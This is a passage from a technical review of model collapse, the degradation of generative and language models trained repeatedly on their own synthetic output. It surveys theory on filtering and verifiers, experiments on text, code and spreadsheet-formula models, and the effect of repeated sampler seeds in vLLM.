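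Real data limits this drift, but the theory guarantees this only when most of the training data is real. Ferbach and colleagues' bound on the distance from real data requires the ratio of synthetic to real examples to be below $1/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of samples the user chooses among. For a user who chooses among four images, more than 75% of the training data would have to be real. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In their CIFAR-10 test, a mixture that was two thirds real kept the class shares roughly even. A deliberately manipulated filter is harder to counter, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to defend against one.

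The table shows the share of vague requests in the training data for the earlier invented example, under different arrangements. It assumes that 30% of real requests are vague and that real examples do not go through the filter.

| Arrangement | After 1 round | After 3 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 19% | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Replacement with 10% real data | 20% | 11% | 6% | 6% |
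| Replacement with 50% real data | 25% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Accumulation, starting from one real batch | 25% | 19% | 13% | 0% |

These figures do not depend on batch size. Without a filter, a small share of real data could stop errors from growing, and larger batches reduced the error that remained. With a filter, 10% real data still leaves vague requests at about a fifth of their true share. The result would be worse if a model wrote the calls for the real requests and those examples then had to pass the same filter.

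Accumulating data slows the loss of vague requests but does not stop it. The original batch stays in the pool but makes up less of it each round, and each new batch has a smaller share of vague requests than the existing pool. In the long run, the vague share falls in proportion to $t^{-4/9}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds, so it halves each time the total number of rounds grows nearly fivefold.

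Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, proved a similar result for data that follows a bell curve. Their filter keeps the examples closest to a single target. Even when data accumulates over rounds, the variance shrinks to zero as a power of the number of rounds, which they call model collapse. They have in mind organisations such as hospitals that compare synthetic data with their own small, unrepresentative records. A software company that checked generated requests against the logs of one product would face the same problem.

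Their image experiments were less clear-cut. In one method, the filter kept the images closest to the average of a skewed reference set. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, this method scored 0.35 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.48 for random selection. On two other image datasets, it scored higher than random selection. A biased filter can apparently still help when the unfiltered output is poor.

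### When a verifier brings lasting gains

Filtering can also make a model better than the one that generated its data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when this happens in a simple classification task with two possible answers. Let $\phi$ be the probability that the verifier keeps a correct example and $\psi$ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

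$$p_\star = \frac{\phi}{\phi+\psi}$$

Above this threshold, the model learns the opposite of the right answers. The generator's error rate is below the threshold when the verifier keeps more correct examples than wrong ones. If a verifier keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones, the threshold is 75%. Training could therefore still work with a generator that is wrong 60% of the time, even though a third of the accepted examples would be wrong.

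Errors in real tool calls tend to cluster, so correct calls could outnumber wrong ones overall but not among vague requests. The theorem also takes the questions as given and doesn't address whether they stay realistic.

Feng and colleagues also showed why a model may need outside help to identify its best answers. They trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was accurate 60% of the time, but the candidate it ranked highest was accurate only 19% of the time. Self-selection did work for news summaries. Llama-2 improved when it trained on the summaries it had assigned the highest probability, while selection by the stronger Llama-3 did about as well as random choice. The researchers attribute the improvement partly to new information from the pool of articles, which was larger than the one the generator had trained on.

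These results cover one round of training. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, followed a linear regression model through many rounds. Their verifier accepts an example if it is close enough to what the verifier's own estimate, $\theta_c$, would predict. If $\theta_k$ is the model's estimate after $k$ rounds, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

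where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit, the noise disappears and the model converges to the verifier's estimate, wherever it started. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the end point.

Lasting gains therefore require the verifier's estimate to be closer to the truth than the first model's. Even a somewhat biased verifier can help in the early rounds, because removing noisy examples reduces the variance. Its bias matters more as the rounds go on, and the early gains can level off or reverse. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents, that they still collapse with verification, but toward the outputs the verifier prefers.

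Yi and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator that began with 500 real handwritten digits, using a verifier trained on 60,000. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000. Much of the improvement presumably came from the real images the verifier had seen, since with weaker verifiers the generator stopped improving early or got worse. They also selected the best 10% of images for each digit separately, because easy digits would otherwise have dominated. A quota for vague requests would serve the same purpose in tool-use data.

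The same reasoning applies to filters for realism. Lu and colleagues had a language model score generated tasks for realism and dropped the low-scoring ones. If developers repeated this over many rounds, Yi and colleagues' result suggests that the requests would move toward what the scoring model rates as plausible for a user. They would become more realistic only to the extent that the scoring model represents real users more accurately than the generator does.

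The amount of data also matters. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that performance first improved and then declined when the amount of filtered data was the same in every round. Performance generally held up better when the amount grew, which fits the role of sampling noise in the regression result, although it declined in some of those runs too.

Occasionally using a better verifier can limit the damage from a biased one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiers that made systematic errors. Using a perfect verifier at one step in ten mostly restored progress where training had levelled off, but it was needed at every second step where training had collapsed.

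*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that focuses labelling on the examples that are hardest for the model, and proves that it converges to an optimal model even if almost all of the non-synthetic data is poor. In tool use, the procedure could offset a filter's tendency to remove difficult requests. However, Yi and colleagues point out that the proof assumes a reliable measure of quality, which developers may have for correctness but rarely have for realism.

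## Controlled experiments on text models

The formulas in the last two sections describe simplified models, and trained networks differ from these models. Researchers have therefore trained text models on their own output for several rounds and measured what changed. Most of these experiments don't filter the output, so they mainly test the predictions for unfiltered data.

The usual measure is perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from 20 equally likely options. Some researchers instead report the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

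### The OPT-125M experiment

Shumailov and colleagues ran the experiment that made model collapse widely known. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on the output. They continued for about ten generations and repeated the whole sequence five times.

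When none of the original data was kept, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. The starting point is uncertain, because the article elsewhere gives 34 for the first model. When a random 10% of the original data went into every round, performance declined only slightly. However, those models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

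*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) reanalyses the published curves and reports that perplexity jumped within one round and then levelled off, with or without the original data. The regression formulas for replacement predict steady growth. The increase was probably limited because each round started from a pretrained model and every generated passage continued a real one.

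Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the last model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The researchers thought repetition might be causing the decline, so they penalised it, but perplexity was then twice the original level.

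The use of beam search to generate the text may explain part of the shift toward likely phrasing. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it would favour common phrasing even in a model that had learned the articles perfectly.

### Replacing data, keeping it, or sampling from it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested their prediction about accumulation on small language models of 9 to 126 million parameters. They trained a new model from scratch in every round, starting from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. They also varied the sampling temperature. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly, which makes the text more predictable. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where round 1 is the model trained on the original stories.

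| Model and temperature | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, replacement | Round 4, replacement with growing data | Round 10, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126M, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

The researchers also tested a version of replacement in which the synthetic dataset grew at the same pace as the accumulated one. For GPT-2, this closed about a third of the gap between replacement and accumulation, so most of the benefit came from keeping the older data.

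Temperature mattered even more. At a temperature of 0.3, replacing the old data each round raised perplexity from about 6 to about 19,000 over ten rounds. When data was accumulated instead, the loss at round 4 was still near its starting value. A developer who samples at low temperature to avoid malformed output, and discards old data, may be speeding up the decline.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic too. Accumulation may not preserve all the variety of the first dataset. In a parallel experiment with an image generator, accumulation preserved the main differences between faces, but details such as glasses became rare.

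Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison with larger models. They fine-tuned the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 on about 12,500 examples of instructions and responses. Over ten rounds, the loss on real examples rose when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed stable when the new data was added to it.

They also tested a method between replacement and accumulation, which keeps all the data but trains on a random sample of fixed size. A developer might do this because accumulation makes each round take more compute than the last. If every round adds as much data as the original set contained, a sample of 12,500 in round 10 would include about 1,250 original examples. The loss rose slowly, usually levelled off, and stayed between the losses for replacement and accumulation. Vu and colleagues argue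 that this method best matches how developers update large models, based on what the makers of Llama, GPT and Phi have disclosed about their data.

Kazdan and colleagues found that a little synthetic data could reduce the loss when real data was scarce, but any amount increased it when real data was plentiful. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues pretrained models on mixtures of real and synthetic data and found that performance fell as the synthetic share rose.

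### OLMo-2 on a billion of its own tokens

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested whether the decline also occurs in capable general-purpose models. They chose OLMo-2, an open model family, because its training text is public, which let them measure perplexity on the original corpus. In each of three rounds, a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters generated a billion tokens and then continued pretraining on them. In some runs the model wrote each passage without a prompt, and in others it was prompted with 3 or 64 tokens of real text.

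| Model | Benchmark average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 59.9 | 11.04 |
| 7B, three rounds, no real text | 58.6 | 11.84 |
| 7B, three rounds, 64 real tokens per passage | 59.0 | 12.01 |
| 13B, before | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| 13B, three rounds, no real text | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| 13B, three rounds, 64 real tokens per passage | 63.6 | 10.12 |

By the third round, the average score on six benchmark tests had fallen by one or two points in every setting, and perplexity had risen by 5% to 9%. However, the 13B model's perplexity had at first improved, to 9.32 after one round without real text.

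Without real text, the smaller model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, fell from 29.0 to 26.0, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 59.8 to 59.4. In the 13B model both scores fell by 1.5 points, so only the smaller model's results fit the idea that models lose rare facts first.

The researchers also used the 7B model to filter its own output. It generated three times as much text as needed, and they kept the third to which it gave the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. After one round, the benchmark averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, compared with 59.5 without a filter and 59.9 before training. At best, the filter restored the starting model's average, and perplexity on the original corpus was slightly worse than without the filter.

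To rule out a problem with the training settings, they also trained the same starting models for one round on a billion tokens of real text. They used Dolmino-Mix, the corpus on which OLMo-2's developers had carried out the second stage of pretraining. The 7B average rose to 60.6 and the 13B average stayed at 65.3, compared with 59.7 and 64.5 on self-generated text. This comparison may flatter real text, since the starting models had not yet been through that second stage. With text from the first-stage corpus, which the models had already trained on, the 13B model scored 65.1. (The published 7B figure for that corpus is a jump of more than six points, which looks like a misprint.)

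The quality of the generated text fell faster than the benchmark scores. When the researchers had GPT-4o compare passages as training material, it preferred the original corpus to the 7B model's text in 86% of cases after one round and 98% after three. When each generated passage began with 64 real tokens, it preferred the original in 79% and 84% of cases. Real openings evidently kept the text closer to the original, though they did little for the benchmark scores. A diversity measure based on similarity between passages showed no consistent relation to performance.

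Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent to naive self-training, and that reported self-improvement probably comes from outside information that people build into the pipeline. The second conclusion fits the theory of verifiers. The first seems strong given a loss of one or two points over three rounds in one model family, although scores fell at both model sizes.

### Why a control on human data matters

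Repeatedly fine-tuning a model on a small dataset can make it worse even if people wrote every example, because the model may memorise the examples or forget what it learned earlier. If an experiment includes only the recursive run, this damage looks like damage from synthetic data. Shumailov and colleagues do not describe a run that kept retraining on the original articles, so it is hard to say how much of their increase in perplexity came from synthetic data and how much from repeated fine-tuning.

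Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, separated the two. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on 5,000 biomedical questions, each with a supporting passage and a human-written answer. In the recursive run, the model then answered all 5,000 questions, and the next model trained on those answers in place of the human ones. In the control run, each new model trained on the human answers again. Both runs continued for three rounds after the first model, with two random seeds. The researchers tested every model on the same 1,000 questions and calculated

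$$\Delta = (R_3 - R_0) - (H_3 - H_0)$$

where $R$ is a score in the recursive run, $H$ is the same score in the human-data control, and the subscript is the round. These are the changes from the first model to the last, averaged over both seeds:

| Measure | 0.5B recursive | 0.5B control | 3B recursive | 3B control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with disease names in the reference answer (F1, from 0 to 1) | −0.101 | −0.009 | −0.134 | +0.010 |
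| Share of named diseases and chemicals found in the passage | −0.165 | +0.054 | −0.241 | +0.086 |
| Similarity of meaning to the reference answer (BERTScore) | −0.015 | −0.012 | −0.028 | −0.010 |
| Answer length in words | +5.8 | +4.2 | +18.2 | −4.6 |
| Perplexity | +9.8 | +11.9 | +7.7 | +3.2 |

In the smaller model, perplexity rose by 9.8 points during recursive training, but it rose even more in the control, which was trained only on human answers. Without the control, the rise would have looked like model collapse. The control also showed about four fifths of the smaller model's decline in BERTScore.

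On other measures, the control strengthens the case against synthetic data. In the 3B model, the share of diseases and chemicals that appeared in the passage fell by 0.24 during recursive training but rose by 0.09 in the control, so the difference attributable to the synthetic answers is 0.33. The same model's answers grew from 42 to 60 words but named fewer of the right diseases.

Bhandari and Lingthep call the comparison mainly descriptive because they had only two seeds. Their control reuses the same human answers, so by the end its model has trained on each one twelve times. New human answers in every round might have given a stronger control. The models always chose the most likely next token, which probably speeds up narrowing, as low temperature did in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment. An answer that names a disease the passage doesn't mention isn't necessarily medically wrong.

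### When the random numbers repeat

Some of the fastest losses of variety may come from the software that generates the text. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a sampler uses random numbers to choose one. In vLLM, a popular program for running models, the sampler draws a random number for each token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to that number.

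Developers often fix the seed, the starting value that determines a run's random numbers, so they can repeat the run exactly. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that if a developer gives vLLM one seed for a whole batch, every request in the batch gets the same random numbers. If the developer keeps that seed for the next round, the requests get the same numbers again.

They also worked out why this matters. If a token has probability $p$ and random number $x$, its chance of being picked, averaged over the other tokens' random numbers, is

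$$w = e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

Suppose "Lisbon" has a probability $p$ of 10% of being the next token in every travel request, and its random number $x$ is 0.05. It will appear in about 64% of the requests. If training on those requests raises $p$ to 30% and the same random number is used again, it will appear in 89%. Averaged over all values of $x$, the chance is exactly $p$, so nobody could spot the problem by examining one request.

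Liu and Han tested this on eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. The table shows the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique in the first batch of text and after three rounds.

| Random numbers | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
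|---|---|---|
| Shared by the batch, same every round | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Shared by the batch, new every round | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| Separate for each request, same every round | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| Separate for each request, new every round | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Models lost variety quickly only when the random numbers were both shared and repeated. This happened in seven of the eight models, and separate seeds prevented it in all seven. In the StableLM-2-1.6B run, a single phrase eventually appeared in every sample. After a later switch to separate seeds, 46% of the model's samples still opened with that phrase.

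Changing the shared seed every round only slowed the process. In two of three longer runs, one phrase had still spread by the eighth round, to 15% of samples in one run and 30% in the other. Liu and Han recommend using a separate seed for every request. The effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7. Most of their results come from a single run per setting.

With separate seeds, five of the eight models still drifted, but slowly. After three rounds, the perplexity of their text, measured by a separate model, was about 1.3 to 2 times its starting value. For StableLM-2-1.6B, the result was the same whether each round started from the original model or from the previous round's weights. *SIGMA* (2026) and *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) use the same comparison to separate the effect of regenerated data from that of inherited weights.

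The other three models became incoherent even with separate seeds. By the third round, 93% of the samples from one of them, Granite-3.3-2B, contained long runs of symbols. Its variety score stayed close to perfect because the samples, though nonsensical, all differed from one another.

Liu and Han also examined the code and data that Kazdan and colleagues released. The code sends 64 identical empty prompts at a time under one seed, which gives every prompt the same set of outputs. In one round of the 27B model's data, three quarters of the rows were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each. These duplicates make that run weaker evidence about recursive training itself, though the counts don't show how much of the decline under replacement they caused. The seed problem presumably doesn't affect the OPT-125M experiment, since standard beam search draws no random numbers.

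### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight meanings of "model collapse". Three concern average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or growth without limit. Four concern the content models produce. Variety may fall toward zero, whole categories may vanish or blur together, rare cases may disappear, or models may invent things that the original data never contained. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

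Whether a model has collapsed can depend on the definition of collapse. OLMo-2 collapsed if any rise in error counts, but three rounds are too few to tell whether its error would grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that OPT-125M's perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. In their view, the experiment shows collapse only in the sense of invented content.

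They also argue that the most severe results depend on unrealistic conditions. One is that synthetic text replaces human text, whereas on the web it is added to the human text already there. Datasets are also growing, and developers are getting better at filtering them. They estimate that even in the simple copying model, developers could train trillions of models on a dataset as large as the public web before collapse became noticeable. They conclude that average error is unlikely to rise catastrophically, but that models will lose some rare cases, though nobody knows how many or how fast.

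This argument is convincing for pretraining on web text, but Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that other settings may differ, and tool-use training differs in important ways. DeepSeek's tasks, for example, did not draw on interactions with real users, so there were no real requests to accumulate. Developers also have good reason to discard old trajectories when a tool's schema changes, and if they do, new data replaces old data instead of adding to it.

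The reassuring results on accumulation mostly concern average error, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work that connected the other meanings of collapse to data accumulation. A model's average error could stay stable while it forgot how to call a rare tool. Xu and colleagues add that developers train one sequence of models, not an average of many, so collapse should be defined by what happens in a single sequence. The guarantees also depend on their assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) gives artificial examples in which collapse occurs arbitrarily quickly even though data accumulates.

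### From free text to tool calls

The findings about the training loop probably carry over to tool use. Old data should slow the decline, conservative sampling should speed it up, and repeated random numbers could spread one phrase through a whole dataset. A study of tool use would also need a control retrained on fixed data, for the same reasons as the biomedical study.

The size of the effects is much harder to transfer to tool use. A 5% rise in perplexity could leave a paragraph readable, but tool calls tolerate far less error. Fine detail also seems more fragile than general meaning. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, found that even one round of rewriting, with no retraining, left hospital notes good enough to predict deaths but noticeably worse for assigning detailed diagnosis codes. The biomedical measure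 of whether named diseases and chemicals appear in the passage is probably the closest of these measures to a tool-use skill, since an assistant must also copy identifiers from earlier replies. However, software would reject many invented identifiers, and none of these experiments had such an external filter.

In many of the experiments, the models also responded to real text in every round. OPT-125M and StableLM continued Wikipedia passages, and the biomedical models answered the same human-written questions each time. The text experiments therefore provide little evidence of how far requests would drift when models write them too, and the risk to realism may be greater than their results indicate.

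## Controlled experiments on code and other structured outputs

Most of the text experiments had no external filter, partly because no simple program can tell whether a paragraph is true. Code is easier to check because a program can parse it, run it and compare the result with the right answer. A program can check tool calls in much the same way. Compiling code is roughly like checking a call against its schema, and running code against tests is like having a verifier inspect the database after a booking.

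Models trained recursively on code lost most of their ability within a few rounds in some experiments and improved in others.

### Four code models over five rounds

Song and colleagues, who proved the self-filter theorem, also ran the broadest of these experiments, using four open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model generated Python code from a fixed pool of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 samples, and the model trained on them for 3,000 steps. Each round's samples replaced the previous round's.

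They compared no filter with two external filters and two self-filters. The compile filter accepted any code that Python could compile. The quality filter accepted samples of at least 50 tokens with little repetition. For the self-filters, the model generated 20,000 samples and a quarter of them were kept. The perplexity filter kept the samples that were most predictable to the model, and the judgement filter kept those that the model was most likely to label "good" rather than "bad".

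The table gives the models' five-round scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems with tests. A score of 0.1 means the model solved 10% of the problems on the first attempt.

| Model and test | Start | No filter | Compile | Quality | Perplexity | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B, HumanEval+ | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| SantaCoder 1.1B, MBPP+ | 0.294 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.069 | 0.032 | 0.058 |
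| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, HumanEval+ | 0.372 | 0.043 | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, MBPP+ | 0.582 | 0.082 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.071 |
| StarCoder2 3B, HumanEval+ | 0.274 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| StarCoder2 3B, MBPP+ | 0.492 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Code Llama 7B, HumanEval+ | 0.287 | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.159 |
| Code Llama 7B, MBPP+ | 0.388 | 0.214 | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.175 | 0.148 |

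Every run ended below its starting score on both HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. Without a filter, Qwen2.5-Coder went from solving 61 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems to solving 7. It declined even faster on the harder competition problems in LiveCodeBench, where its score fell from 0.238 to 0.053 or lower after a single round, whichever filter it used.

### Code that compiles but doesn't work

Song and colleagues report that in Qwen2.5-Coder's fifth round, 33.4% of the unfiltered training samples executed, compared with 89.8% of those that passed the compile filter. Yet the model trained with the compile filter kept only about a quarter of its original HumanEval+ score. Compiling checks only syntax, so a function can compile and still return the wrong answer for every input, just as a flight search with the two airports swapped can fit its schema.

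The 89.8% figure is also probably too high. It equals the share of samples that passed the compile filter, so it may count code that compiled, not code that ran. A separate analysis of 500 samples from a compile-filtered run gives a pass rate of 88.2%, but only 12.0% of the samples ran without an error. The researchers also counted as passes the 76.2% that stopped at a failed import, typically because a library was missing.

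By the fifth round, the model needed only 5,568 samples to produce 5,000 that compiled, so the compile filter removed little and the accepted data was close to the model's raw output. The model had learned to write code that compiles, but the filter did not steer it toward writing correct programs.

### Did the external filters do better?

Song and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that stable recursive training requires checks from outside the model, although theory gives it some support. None of their runs was stable, and the judgement self-filter had the best final HumanEval+ score in three of the four models and the second best in the other. Averaged over the models, it scored 0.127 on HumanEval+, against 0.108 for the compile filter and 0.088 for no filter. On MBPP+, using no filter gave the highest average (0.122) and the compile filter gave the lowest (0.081).

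The researchers argue that the judgement filter came to approve samples regardless of whether they were correct, because its scores rose while correctness fell. The pass rate can't confirm this, since the filter always kept the top-scoring quarter. The accepted samples are better evidence against the filter, because in Qwen2.5-Coder's fifth round 32.0% of them executed, a slightly lower share than with no filter.

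The experiment also never tried a strong external filter. Neither of its two filters ran code against tests of correctness, and the researchers acknowledge that the filters cover only part of what a human reviewer would check. The results therefore show only that weak external filters are not enough.

Many of the differences between filters may be due to chance. The paper describes 200 attempts per problem, but every HumanEval+ score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 164, which suggests only one attempt at each. At scores near 0.1, the standard error would then be about 0.023, or roughly four problems. Each result also comes from a single training run.

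One of the paper's experiments suggests how much such runs can vary. The researchers deliberately reversed some of the compile filter's decisions for Qwen2.5-Coder. After five rounds, the model kept 23% of its starting score on the original version of HumanEval with no decisions reversed, 4% with 5% reversed, and 26% with 20% reversed. A less accurate filter should not produce a better model, so swings of this size are probably noise.

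They also tested a real-data anchor. With filtering but no anchor, a model kept 25% of its starting score after five rounds. When 250 newly verified examples made up 5% of each round's data, it kept 18%. This result also comes from one noisy run, so it is weak evidence that anchors don't work, but it does suggest that a 5% anchor doesn't easily prevent the decline.

### How much of the loss came from repeated rounds

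Nearly three quarters of the total drop in HumanEval+ scores across all 20 runs occurred in the first round. Each model had then trained only on the original model's output, so errors could not yet have compounded. Some runs declined little or not at all afterwards. With the compile filter, Code Llama solved 29 HumanEval+ problems after one round and 28 after five, and Qwen2.5-Coder's MBPP+ score rose from 0.045 to 0.127.

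Fine-tuning itself may have caused part of the early damage. Song and colleagues had no control trained for the same number of steps on human-written code, and the biomedical experiment in the previous section showed how misleading results can be without one. Their training losses were mostly between 0.02 and 0.06, a perplexity below 1.07. The models could predict their training samples almost perfectly, either because they had memorised them or because the samples were very repetitive. Either would make a model worse at solving new problems.

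In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B on 50,000 Python samples, had it generate 50,000 new ones, and trained the next model only on those, without filtering them. They repeated this for ten generations. The perplexity of the generated code, measured with the first fine-tuned model, rose over the generations and became more variable.

This shows drift, because later models wrote code that the first model would have been less likely to write. It doesn't show narrowing, because a model that had settled on a few common templates would probably produce more predictable code, with lower perplexity. The researchers did not test whether the code worked, and they had no control that kept retraining on the original samples. StarCoder2, another language model, had generated those samples, and its developers had kept the ones that passed an execution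 check.

*Chasing Shadows* is mainly a review of 72 papers on language models and computer security. Evertz and colleagues found that 10 of these papers trained models on generated data and that none of the 10 discussed the risk of collapse.

### Training on correct answers only

In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) also replaced the data in every round, but kept only correct answers. In each round, a model wrote ten solutions to every problem in a training set. A program discarded the wrong ones, and the model trained for one pass on a sample of the rest, with at most one solution per problem. They used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2.

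The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last two columns show how often at least one of 50 attempts was correct for code, and at least one of 20 for mathematics.

| Model and test | Rounds | First attempt, before | First attempt, after | Many attempts, before | Many attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
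| 2B, CodeContests | 4 | 0.90% | 1.14% | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| 9B, CodeContests | 3 | 5.1% | 7.9% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| 2B, GSM8K | 4 | 41.9% | 57.6% | 76.0% | 83.2% |
| 9B, GSM8K | 3 | 66.4% | 82.4% | 88.4% | 90.2% |

The gains on code are small. On an average attempt at the 140 test problems, the 9B model went from solving about 7 to about 11, and the smaller model solved a third of a problem more than before. The mathematics results are much stronger, though some of that gain may come from better formatting, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected format exactly.

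As in Song and colleagues' experiment, most of the change came in the first round, but here it was an improvement. On GSM8K, that round accounted for 15 of the 16 points the 9B model gained. Later rounds raised first-attempt accuracy slightly, but the chance of success over many attempts hardly changed. Costello and colleagues suspect a mild loss of variety, with the model concentrating on solutions it is already confident about.

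Their comparison with human data supports the same conclusion. After one round of training on 6,000 of its own correct GSM8K solutions, the 2B model solved 51.6% of the problems at the first attempt and 81.0% within 20 attempts. After training on 6,000 human-written solutions instead, it solved fewer at the first attempt (44.0%) but more within 20 attempts (85.6%).

Keeping only correct answers also removes hard problems, much as it removed vague travel requests in the earlier example. The 2B model solved CodeContests problems 0.9% of the time on average, and a problem with that success rate has only about a 9% chance of yielding a correct solution in ten attempts. The training data for code therefore probably came mostly from the easiest problems.

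### Training against the model's own mistakes

In *Formula SPIN*, Xie (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to turn questions about spreadsheets into formulas. The model first trained on about 53,000 questions with reference formulas. Then, in each of four rounds, the model wrote its own formula for each question, and the next model learned to prefer the reference formula over that one.

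If $f$ is the reference formula and $f'$ the one the old model wrote, the training minimises the average of

$$w(f')\,\log\left(1+e^{-\lambda m}\right), \qquad m = \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(f)}{p_{\text{old}}(f)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(f')}{p_{\text{old}}(f')}$$

where $w$ is a weight and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the margin $m$ counts. The margin grows when the new model makes the reference more likely, or its predecessor's formula less likely, than the old model did. When the old model's formula is identical to the reference, $m$ is always zero and there is nothing to learn. Progress should therefore slow as the model gets closer to the references, and the final round did bring the smallest gain.

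The weight depends on what happens when a program runs both formulas. A formula that gives the wrong result gets a weight of 1. One that fails to run, or matches the reference exactly, gets zero. One that is written differently but gives the right result gets at most 0.25, because `SUM(A1:A5)` and `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5` are both correct. When Xie penalised every difference equally, the same formula could be the right answer in one example and a mistake in another, and performance began to fall after the first round. Tool calls have the same problem, because a call that states an optional argument's default value does the same thing as one that omits it.

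Over the four rounds, the share of formulas that gave the right result rose from 81.1% to 87.1%, and the share that matched the reference exactly rose from 68.2% to 74.9%. Xie also ran a kind of control that the code experiments lacked, with three more passes of ordinary training on the reference formulas. This lowered the share of right results to 79.2%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. On 2,167 examples from a different collection of spreadsheets, the share of right results also rose, from 71.7% to 78.5%.

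The higher rate of exact matches partly reflects a change of style. Without the penalty for correct formulas that differed from the reference, the model gave the right result 86.9% of the time, almost as often as with the full method, but matched the reference only 70.1% of the time. The penalty mostly taught it to write formulas the way the dataset does. This narrowing is deliberate, but the dataset isn't an ideal example to copy, since about 18% of the 500 reference formulas that Xie inspected could have been shorter or more natural.

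### Why the outcomes differ

The number of rounds doesn't explain why some models got better and others worse. The improving loops ran for only three or four rounds, but the models in Song and colleagues' experiment had already lost much of their ability after one. Fixed prompts don't explain it either, since that experiment also used the same pool of prompts throughout.

The more likely explanation is that every prompt in the loops that improved came with a reference answer or a set of tests. Costello and colleagues' single-round comparison on GSM8K is the most direct evidence. The 2B model initially solved 41.9% of problems with one attempt and 76.0% with twenty. After training on 2,000 of its own unfiltered solutions, it solved 45.1% and 71.6%. With 2,000 correct solutions, it solved 52.5% and 83.0%. Filtering made the model more accurate and prevented the loss of variety that appeared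 after one round of unfiltered training.

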